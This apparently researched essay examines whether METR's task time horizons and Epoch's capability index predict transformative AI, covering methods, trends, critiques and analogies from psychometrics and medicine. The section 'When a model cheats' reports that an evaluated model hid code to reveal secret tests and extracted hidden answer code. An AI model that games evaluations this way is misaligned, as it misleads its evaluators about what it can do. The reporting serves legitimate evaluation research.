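# Do task time horizons and other benchmark scores predict transformative AI?

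## The question and the capabilities to be forecast

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the same task. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025 and applies it mostly to software work. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, an article on METR's paper in the newsletter Second Thoughts, puts the 50% horizon of GPT-2 (2019) at about two seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives later values of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's margin of error on the last figure runs from 5 to 66 hours.

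Many people draw conclusions from this series that go well beyond software. They reason that models complete ever longer tasks and so will soon do research on their own, run businesses or build their successors. An article in The Indian Express describes how the last of these might happen. AI systems that reliably do very long programming tasks might become able to train a better model, which trains a better one in turn, until the result far surpasses human intelligence. Chris Painter, METR's president, says in the article that the most likely path to this outcome is the full automation of AI research and development.

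### Why forecasters need a proxy

Forecasters want to predict when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. They cannot observe it in advance. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, describes the same difficulty for policymakers. At the start of 2025 nobody could yet observe many of the risks on his list, such as automated cyberattacks or upheaval in the labour market, but a government that waited until it understood them well might have waited too long. Forecasters therefore look for a proxy that they can measure today and use to estimate when transformative AI will arrive.

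The usual proxy is a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Scores are harder to use for forecasting because they can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the resulting S-shaped curve. While a model is far too weak for the benchmark, its score stays at the level of guessing, even if the model is improving. When its ability is close to the difficulty of the questions, the score rises with ability. Once the model is far too strong, the score levels off near the top, and further gains in ability barely change it. Researchers then call the benchmark saturated.

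In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the RAND research organisation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A harder benchmark then replaces the old one, but the two sets of scores are not comparable, so there is no long trend line to extend. Second Thoughts gives the example of someone with a chart of speech-recognition scores in 2013, who might have estimated the scores for 2015 but could not have foreseen from that chart that reading comprehension would take off after 2016.

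*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, starts from another complaint, that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores is unclear. A model that answers 75% of a set of science questions is better than one that answers 60%, but the scores don't show what work either model could take over.

Measuring tasks by how long they take people helps with both problems. Every task has a length, so researchers can place very easy and very hard tests on one scale, and most people have some sense of what an hour's work is. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long an expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts each model's chance of success from that length. The scale has no upper limit, but any actual set of tasks has a longest one, which is why the estimate for Claude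 Opus 4.6 is so imprecise.

### Models, agents and how they learn

The forecasts concern frontier models. Obsolete's book excerpt *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* uses the term for cutting-edge general-purpose systems, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

METR runs such a model as an agent. A program passes the model's output to tools such as a command line, returns the results to the model, and repeats this until the model submits its work or reaches its usage limit. METR's tasks include debugging code, setting up servers and training small AI models. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) write that an agent needs to be able to plan, use tools and work autonomously towards a goal over an extended period.

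Developers build up these abilities largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires scores that are quick, cheap and correct, which developers can get for checkable tasks. They can run code against tests, for example, or compare a mathematical answer with a known solution. Judgement tasks are those where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as an example and reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply in such cases.

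People who design benchmarks also tend to pick checkable tasks, because they want quick, cheap scores. Lee observes that much ordinary work is different, because tasks depend on one another, other people are involved, the goal shifts along the way, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the result is any good. A note by one of the time-horizon paper's main authors, published by METR (2026), adds that developers can turn any task with an automatic score into a training exercise. To write scorable tasks that do not overstate the models' abilities at all, a benchmark designer would have to make them more realistic than the exercises inside the AI companies, which is hard.

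Extrapolation means continuing a trend past the last measurement. Cotra (2026) gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. Two doublings would give 20 hours, so the trend implied somewhat less than that by the end of 2026. Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed 24 hours because recent doublings might have been faster than the long-run rate. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

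### Three capabilities and how to recognise them

Transformative AI is too broad to test a proxy against. It is easier to use narrower capabilities that could bring it about, and to specify what an observer would see if AI had each one. The three that matter most here are autonomous research, because it could speed up technology in general; the production of wealth, because a transformed economy is a large part of what people mean by transformation; and self-improvement, because it could make everything else happen sooner.

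Autonomous research means that AI carries out research projects without human direction. Evidence of it would be a finished project whose results experts accept, and in which nobody had to supply the question, correct the course or rescue the work partway through. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a narrower measure, the share of research tasks at the company that agents complete on their own, grouped by the hours of human work each would require. This is useful, but a task of a few hours is only part of a project, and someone still has to decide which tasks are worth doing and interpret the combined results.

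The evidence that AI can produce wealth is income that it earns, or paid work that it delivers and customers accept. Sales by AI companies are weaker evidence, since customers may be paying for help that leaves most of the work to people. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar capability when they define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems capable of performing most economically valuable work at or above human level. They distinguish this capability from deployment, when firms put the system to use, and from the change in society that may follow.

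The choice of target moves the forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median was 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to deploy the machines. If that gap is even roughly right, AI could have an ability long before anyone earns much from it, so low income from AI would be weak evidence that the ability is missing.

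OpenAI defines recursive self-improvement as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. To show that AI has sped up AI progress, an investigator has to compare the present pace with an earlier one and separate AI's contribution from other possible causes, such as more computing power, new staff, better data, or a breakthrough by a human researcher. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set itself the threshold of its AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In 2026 METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data to estimate the speed-up and AI's share of it.

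This measure has two limitations. First, employees can work faster without progress speeding up as much. A programmer who writes code in half the time does not produce better models twice as fast if the experiments still have to wait for chips. Second, one of METR's main pieces of evidence on the pace at Anthropic was the test scores of successive models, so a speed-up calculated this way is not fully independent of the benchmarks that forecasters would like to check against it.

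### The trend, its continuation and its reach

Kwa and colleagues wrote that if their results generalise to real-world software tasks, extrapolation predicts that within five years AI systems will be able to automate many software tasks that now take people a month. Popular versions of this forecast usually drop the condition and replace "software tasks" with work in general. They therefore combine three claims that each need separate support.

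- The trend is real. Horizons on METR's tasks have grown at about the stated rate, and the growth is not a product of unsuitable tasks or bad estimates of human time. This is a question about measurement.
- The trend will continue. Past data alone cannot settle this. It depends on whether the things that drove the growth, such as computing power, money and better training methods, go on increasing, and on whether they go on having the same effect.
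- The trend carries over to the target capabilities. Growth on METR's tasks is a guide to growth in autonomous research, wealth production or self-improvement. To support this, a forecaster has to compare horizons with separate observations of those capabilities.

The trend in task time horizons could be real and still stop next year, or it could continue for a decade without similar gains in work outside the benchmarks. Refuting the trend would remove one reason to expect transformative AI soon, but it would not show that transformative AI is far off.

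Benchmark trends can also carry over to real work to different degrees, and the kind of shortfall matters for forecasting. Suppose the horizon on real research work is a tenth of the horizon on METR's tasks, but both double every seven months. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so real research lags the benchmark by a constant 23 months or so, and a forecaster can correct for that. If the horizon on real research instead doubles only every 14 months, the ratio between the two horizons also doubles every 14 months, and a date forecast from the benchmark becomes less accurate the further ahead it lies. Second Thoughts describes such differences in pace as quite possible and compares them with manufacturing, where costs fall as production grows but fall more slowly for wind turbines than for transistors.

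The parties to the dispute accept different claims. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, derives dates for very capable AI from the horizon trend, so it needs all three claims to be at least roughly true. It has called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Witkin quotes and attacks this remark in *Against the METR graph*. The remark only compares METR's benchmark with others, so one can accept it and still think all the benchmarks are poor.

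METR's note on limitations defends the trend and its long-run slope, one doubling every six to seven months, but draws few other conclusions from it. A horizon of several hours does not mean that people can delegate every shorter task to AI. The note calls speculation about what a horizon of months or years would bring "fraught".

Witkin considers the benchmark's tasks too contrived and its human completion times too unreliable. He concludes that it provides almost no information about whether AI will replace most knowledge workers, endanger humanity or make everyone rich.

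Naam, a more recent critic, is kinder to METR in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and focuses his objection on the third claim. He argues that extrapolated horizons greatly overstate the length of research task that AI can handle inside AI companies, and that the gap is widening. METR has been trying to make its tests more like such work. In November 2026 it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgement. In METR's post on the new results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) argue that the capabilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

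## How time horizons and capability indices are calculated

METR's time horizon relates an AI agent's successes to task difficulty, measured by how long skilled people need for the same tasks. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, without using human times to measure difficulty. Both methods fit S-shaped curves to successes and failures.

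### The tasks and their human times

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, dates from January 2026 and has 228 tasks. Of these, 66 are "software atomic actions", 157 come from a collection named HCAST and 5 come from another named RE-Bench (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). The atomic actions are single steps that take people 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with tasks from about a minute to 30 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the paper that introduced the time horizon measure, describes a 9-minute task (fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation) and an 8-hour one (rewrite a trading program for a graphics chip, aiming to make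 it 30 times faster). RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning engineering problems, all rated at eight hours.

METR measures how long tasks take by paying people to do them and timing the attempts. For the original suite of 170 tasks, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The contractors had about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. METR's own staff did the atomic actions in a special web app, because the usual set-up adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds, which is longer than a two-second task itself.

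METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because human times tend to differ by multiples, and because it predicts AI success better than the ordinary average.

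METR leaves out failed attempts when it calculates a task's length. Many contractors failed for reasons that would not apply to an AI. They got bored, lacked the right expertise, or gave up early because the pay scheme made it worth moving on to another task. But often fewer than half the attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and if the people who failed would have needed longer, METR's figures for those tasks are too low. When Kwa and colleagues applied their own formula to contractors paid for up to eight hours per task, they got a 50% time horizon of about an hour and a half, which they consider artificially low.

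RE-Bench instead gave contractors a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could. The average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours became the pass mark. A METR researcher estimates the length of tasks that nobody attempted or completed.

### From success rates to a horizon

The agent attempts each task six to eight times, and software marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Some tasks closely resemble each other (one family consists of crosswords of different sizes), so METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n. It then fits a logistic curve to the results of each model separately:

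log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds and t is the human time in minutes. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, which are 1 when p is 50% and 4 when p is 80%. The fitting procedure chooses the a and b that make the model's actual results most probable. The logarithm of the odds falls by the slope, b, each time the task length doubles. METR writes the equation with the 50% horizon as one of the two unknowns, which gives the same curve.

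To read off a horizon, choose p and solve for t. At 50% the odds are 1 and their natural logarithm is 0, so log₂(t₅₀) = a/b. At 80% the logarithm of the odds is 1.386, so log₂(t₈₀) = (a − 1.386)/b. Subtracting the second from the first gives the distance between the two horizons, measured in doublings:

log₂(t₅₀/t₈₀) = 1.386/b

For example, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the original suite at 289 minutes and announced an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.4 doublings, so the slope b is 1.386/3.4, or about 0.4. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third. The curve falls slowly, from a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task to 43% on an eight-hour one. For the models in the original paper, 80% horizons were only four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to steeper slopes of roughly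 0.5 to 0.7.

A 99% horizon calculated with the same formula is too sensitive to the slope to be useful. The logarithm of the odds at 99% is 4.6, so a slope of 0.4 puts the 99% horizon more than 11 doublings below the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 that would be about 7 seconds, while a slope of 0.6 would give nearly a minute and a half. The fitted slope depends on very few failures on easy tasks, and there is hardly any direct evidence at that level of reliability. METR's January 2026 note on limitations estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths. A model that succeeds 99% of the time would fail only about three of them. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

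The 50% and 80% horizons are less independent than they look, because both come from the same curve, which has only two parameters. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by changing all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this strictly improved the model's results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Under a steep logistic curve, failure on a very easy task is nearly impossible, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower and the 50% horizon longer. Changing them to successes allowed a steeper curve.

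A mistake in the fitting had a similar effect. Until March 2026, METR's procedure included a penalty on steep slopes, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 above predate the correction.

### What a horizon of several hours means

METR's note defines an AI's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that the AI can replace with a 50% success rate. A five-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the AI can run unattended for five hours. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. An agent could also run for days and still have a short horizon if it kept repeating the same steps without making progress.

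The steps of a long task must also depend on one another. METR's page of current estimates gives the example of 1,000 separate maths problems that take an hour each. Solving them all is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

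A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length may succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours at the time, did on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length must therefore affect which of these tasks the model can do.

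### The trend and its error bars

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. The slope of this line gives the doubling time. The original paper reported 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, and 204 days for the 80% horizon. METR's January 2026 comparison of the old and new suites shows how much the answer depends on the starting year:

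| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not rerun the earliest models on the new suite, so the figure for 2019 onwards in the right-hand column uses those models' results from the old suite. Five more doublings would take 2.7 years at the slowest rate in the table and 15 months at the fastest.

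Growth looks faster in recent years, but part of the difference between the columns comes from the choice of tasks. On the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which is a natural result of adding tasks without a strict selection rule.

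METR calculates the error bars by bootstrapping. Its program randomly resamples task families, then tasks within them, then attempts, and repeats the calculation thousands of times to see how much the result varies. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% interval was 110 to 1,268 minutes on the original suite. On the larger suite, the estimate rose to 320 minutes and the interval narrowed to 170 to 729 minutes. That is still about a factor of two in either direction, so it makes little sense to rank two models whose horizons differ by 20%. The trend across models is more certain than any one model's horizon, because a suite with unusually easy tasks raises most models' horizons together and leaves the slope much the same.

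The intervals widen at the top because there are so few long tasks. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and estimates for the rest. No task is longer than about 30 hours. Once a model can do most of the longest tasks, it fails too rarely for METR to tell at what task length its success rate drops to 50%. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR now labels estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged suite nearly saturated.

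The original suite also had few mid-length tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models' horizons fell during 2025. The topics of these tasks are public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to.

More long tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one human attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it.

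### When a model cheats

METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it examined in June 2026, depended mostly on what counted as a success. The model often exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed a secret set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard agent program.

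METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

- Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures, which is METR's standard practice, gives 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remain for several of the most informative long tasks.
- Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

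The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. That is about four and a half doublings, or between 13 months and two and a half years of progress at the rates in the table above. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

The standard rule of scoring cheating as failure is reasonable, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the work. But it might still have been able to do the work honestly. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that this model was not far ahead of its competitors. The time horizon therefore added little to what those measures already suggested about the model.

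### Can the human times be trusted?

Witkin mainly criticizes the human completion times. By his count, METR had 286 successful attempts for the 97 HCAST tasks in the original suite, or about three per task, and many came from the same contractors. METR recruited them mostly through its employees' professional contacts and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more if they worked slowly. METR also offered bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus, and Witkin thinks most contractors would still have gained by taking longer.

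Witkin's best evidence comes from the paper itself. METR gave contractors some programming problems from one of its own software projects, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Witkin argues that if a task takes a contractor five hours but would take someone who knows the software only one, it is misleading to say that an AI that completes it can do five hours of human work.

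This is a fair criticism of how people often describe the results, but it matters less for the measurement if the reader knows whose time is being measured. Kwa and colleagues found that the models did roughly as well on these problems as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer with little background knowledge.

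Defenders of the graph often argue that errors in the human times don't change the doubling time, because if every time is five times too long, every horizon is too. Witkin replies that the errors may not be uniform. Specialists might do the long tasks far faster than METR's contractors did, but very short tasks can't get much shorter. The true range of task lengths would then be narrower and the growth in horizons slower. He adds that METR's confidence intervals leave out errors in the human times, because the resampling treats those times as fixed.

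METR responds in its note that even errors that grow with task length should not affect the doubling time much, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. Adding random noise to the human times also had a minimal effect on the original results.

A rough calculation supports METR's finding of exponential growth over the long run. Time horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a factor of about 8,700, or 13.1 doublings. If the short horizons are right but the longest ones are five times too long, the true growth is 10.8 doublings, and the doubling time is about 240 days instead of 196. If the longest ones are 18 times too long, the doubling time is about 290 days, which is much slower, but the growth is still exponential.

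The reply is weaker over shorter periods. On version 1.1, growth from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes is only 6.5 doublings. If the Opus figure were five times too high, the doubling time since 2023 would be about 200 days instead of 131, and the apparent acceleration would disappear. METR acknowledges this problem in its note, which credits the point to Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the note's author. Most of the longer tasks have no human times, so METR could have systematically misjudged their length and, as a result, how much progress sped up in 2025.

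The errors may not run in the direction Witkin suggests. METR compared contractors with its maintainers on four problems. Contractors were 14 to 19 times slower on the three that took a maintainer five minutes, and about five and a half times slower on the one that took 20 minutes. Recordings of contractors also showed that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Both findings suggest that the short times may be more inflated than the long ones, which would make true growth faster than measured, but four problems are far too few to settle the matter.

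The individual times are noisy. METR's March 2026 analysis estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task for which METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard version.

This noise matters most at the top of the range, because the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates. METR tried to correct for this by adding extra noise to the times, seeing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. With the current type of curve, the correction lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by roughly 25% to 40%, but hardly changed the horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. METR stresses that the method is very uncertain,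 but if it is even roughly right, noise in the times has exaggerated the most recent part of the trend.

Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers in training. In version 1.1, the problems and solutions of 28 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks are public. When METR left out the public tasks, most 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, in either direction. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from about 12 hours to a little over 7, mainly because it had done so well on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

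### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI estimates difficulty from the AI scores themselves, so it doesn't need human completion times. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as more capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models score badly on it. These two estimates depend on each other, but item-response theory can solve for both at once. Examiners use this set of statistical methods to compare students who sat different exams.

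In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Epoch AI researchers and two co-authors from Google DeepMind use the equation

score = σ(α·(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α a slope for each benchmark. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%.

A small example shows how this puts models on one scale even when they took different benchmarks. Suppose both slopes are 1. Model A scores 50% on benchmark X, so its capability equals X's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on X, so its capability is 2 units higher. B scores 50% on a second benchmark, Y, so Y must be 2 units harder than X. Model A never took Y, but the equation predicts that it would score 12%. The paper did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values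 that best fit all the scores together.

The data don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. For example, adding 10 to every C and D gives the same predictions. The paper therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index now estimates the values with Bayesian methods, which account for uncertainty, according to Epoch AI's methodology page. It also uses a more convenient scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, sorts the index's benchmarks into coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing.

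Epoch AI warns that a score on the index is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. A gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index was launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. This is only a rule of thumb. It implies four doublings between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but METR's estimates on the original suite are about three doublings apart, at 18 minutes for the first release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 138 minutes for GPT-5.

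### What each measure gains and loses

METR's method is a modified form of item-response theory. Kwa and colleagues replaced each task's estimated difficulty with the logarithm of its human time, and gave each model its own slope instead of giving one to each task, as is standard. METR can therefore calculate a model's horizon without using data from other models. In the ECI, by contrast, new scores for one model can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty and so shift other models' ECI scores.

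The ECI covers far more than software, and Epoch AI can add a harder benchmark without paying anyone to spend weeks on it. This doesn't remove the ceiling entirely. When a benchmark is new and no model does well on it, there is little information about how hard it is, and the paper says its own estimates for such benchmarks are probably too high. The index also leaves out models from before 2023, according to a reader's comment on Epoch AI's launch post, whereas METR's series goes back to GPT-2.

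A single number also hides differences between models. In the paper, Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on one that uses images. Google's models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Two models with the same ECI could therefore differ a good deal in the skills that a particular forecast depends on. METR's horizon is also a single number, but it is based on a narrower range of work.

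The two measures agree fairly well. Epoch AI's paper used about 60% of the models METR had tested to fit a formula linking capability scores to the logarithm of the time horizon, then checked it on the remaining 40%. The formula accounted for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%. The METR trend is therefore probably not just a peculiarity of METR's tasks, but agreement between tests provides little evidence about work outside them.

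An ECI score doesn't show what work a model can do. A forecaster can extend the ECI's trend to 170 points, but can't tell from the index whether a model at 170 could do a month-long software project. To convert points into hours, the forecaster has to use METR's data on how long tasks take humans, and METR has no reliable horizons above 16 hours to check the conversion against.

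## What shows that a proxy is predictive without being part of the target

Forecasters need evidence that METR's time horizon and the ECI have predictive validity, not just that the two measures agree. A measure has predictive validity if it forecasts a separately observed outcome, such as a finished research project or income from paid work. This differs from construct validity, which is whether a measure captures the ability it is said to measure. For example, a test could measure spelling perfectly but not help predict who will become a good surgeon.

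A proxy can also predict something it isn't part of. A barometer's needle isn't part of the weather, but its fall predicts a storm. Holding the needle still won't prevent the storm, and it makes the barometer useless for predicting one. Time horizons might likewise predict transformative AI for years and then stop, depending on why the two were connected.

### Four ways a proxy can relate to its target

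The proxy may be part of the target capability, it may cause the target, both may have a common cause, or both may merely rise with time. Past data can look the same in all four cases because the proxy and the target both rise. Forecasters can tell the four cases apart when somebody raises the proxy on its own.

| Relation | Example | Effect on the target of raising only the proxy |
|---|---|---|
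| Component | Writing code is part of AI research | Research improves as far as coding was holding it back |
| Cause | Sales of a coding product pay for the chips that researchers need | Research improves if the company spends the money that way |
| Common cause | More computing power in training improves both exam answers and research ability | None |
| Shared rise over time | Time horizons and the number of known planets outside the solar system have both grown since 2019 | None |

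A proxy can have several of these relations to its target at once. Software skill is a component of AI research, and it probably also shares causes, such as the ability to plan, with other parts of research. A forecaster who knows only that time horizons and research output have risen together can't tell how much of the correlation comes from software skill being part of research and how much comes from shared causes.

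### Vocabulary tests and hiring tests

Vocabulary tests are a good proxy for general intelligence, even though most people would not call knowing words the core of intelligence, which they associate more with reasoning and solving unfamiliar problems. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as a single general factor. *Has Cognitive Ability Become More Important for Education and the Labor Market?* analyses 15 tests from Project Talent, a large survey of American high-school students. The correlation with the general factor was 0.85 for vocabulary, compared with 0.56 for arithmetic and 0.55 for advanced high-school maths.

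Some researchers therefore use a vocabulary test as a quick substitute for a full intelligence test. *Hot and Cool Executive Functions in Adolescence* used the vocabulary part of a standard children's test because it correlated most strongly with general intelligence. Part of the correlation is automatic, since researchers use the vocabulary score to calculate the general intelligence factor. Results outside the tests are better evidence. According to *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria*, tests that correlate more strongly with the general factor also tend to predict school and work performance better.

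Psychologists still disagree about why vocabulary and reasoning are linked. If a common cause, such as some general efficiency of the brain, produces both, then teaching people words will not make them reason better. Alternatively, each ability may help the other to grow. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started as better reasoners gained more vocabulary, as we would expect if each ability helps the other. Under either explanation, a vocabulary test could predict the general ability of people who picked up words in the ordinary way, but it would not be a good test for somebody who had spent the previous month memorising word definitions.

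Employers' use of ability tests shows that the strength of such a link is hard to establish even with a century of data. In 1998 Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between general mental ability tests and job performance at 0.51. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) concluded that this and many similar figures were too high.

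The error came from a correction for range restriction. Employers hire people with high scores, so scores vary less among employees than among applicants, which makes the correlation among employees misleadingly low. If an employer hires the top half of applicants purely on a test, the correction can raise the correlation by 67%. But in most studies, the people tested were existing employees hired on some other basis, and the appropriate correction is then usually under 10%. Researchers had often applied the large correction to all studies.

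A follow-up by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, put the correlation for ability tests at 0.31, later updated to 0.23. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the predictor accounts for, so the estimated share fell from 26% to about 10%, and then to 5%. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends the older corrections and disputes that the true correlation is much lower.

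The revised list is also evidence on whether a proxy should be part of its target. Tests specific to the job scored highest, at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.40 for tests of job knowledge. Work samples, in which applicants do part of the job, scored 0.33, barely above the 0.31 for general ability. Being part of the target helps a proxy predict it, but less than one might expect, and a general test that contains none of the job can still be of some use.

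Comparisons of AI models usually span a wide range of ability, which inflates the correlations between measures. Almost any two measures will correlate strongly across models from GPT-2 to the latest frontier models, but the same two might hardly correlate among the frontier models of a single year.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers often can't wait to see whether a treatment makes patients live longer, so they measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour, and call it a surrogate endpoint. They need to know when a treatment's effect on the surrogate is good evidence of its effect on the outcome that patients care about.

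Prentice gave a strict answer in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* breaks this down into four conditions, where Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome:

- Z affects T.
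- Z affects S.
- T depends on S.
- Once S is known, Z provides no further information about T. In symbols, P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The last condition, that the whole effect of the treatment on the outcome shows up in the surrogate, is the hardest to meet. Two patients with the same blood pressure must have the same risk of a stroke, even if only one of them reached it by taking the drug. A drug that lowers blood pressure but also damages the kidneys could fail this condition. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice. One reason is that no trial of a realistic size can show that the surrogate captures the whole effect.

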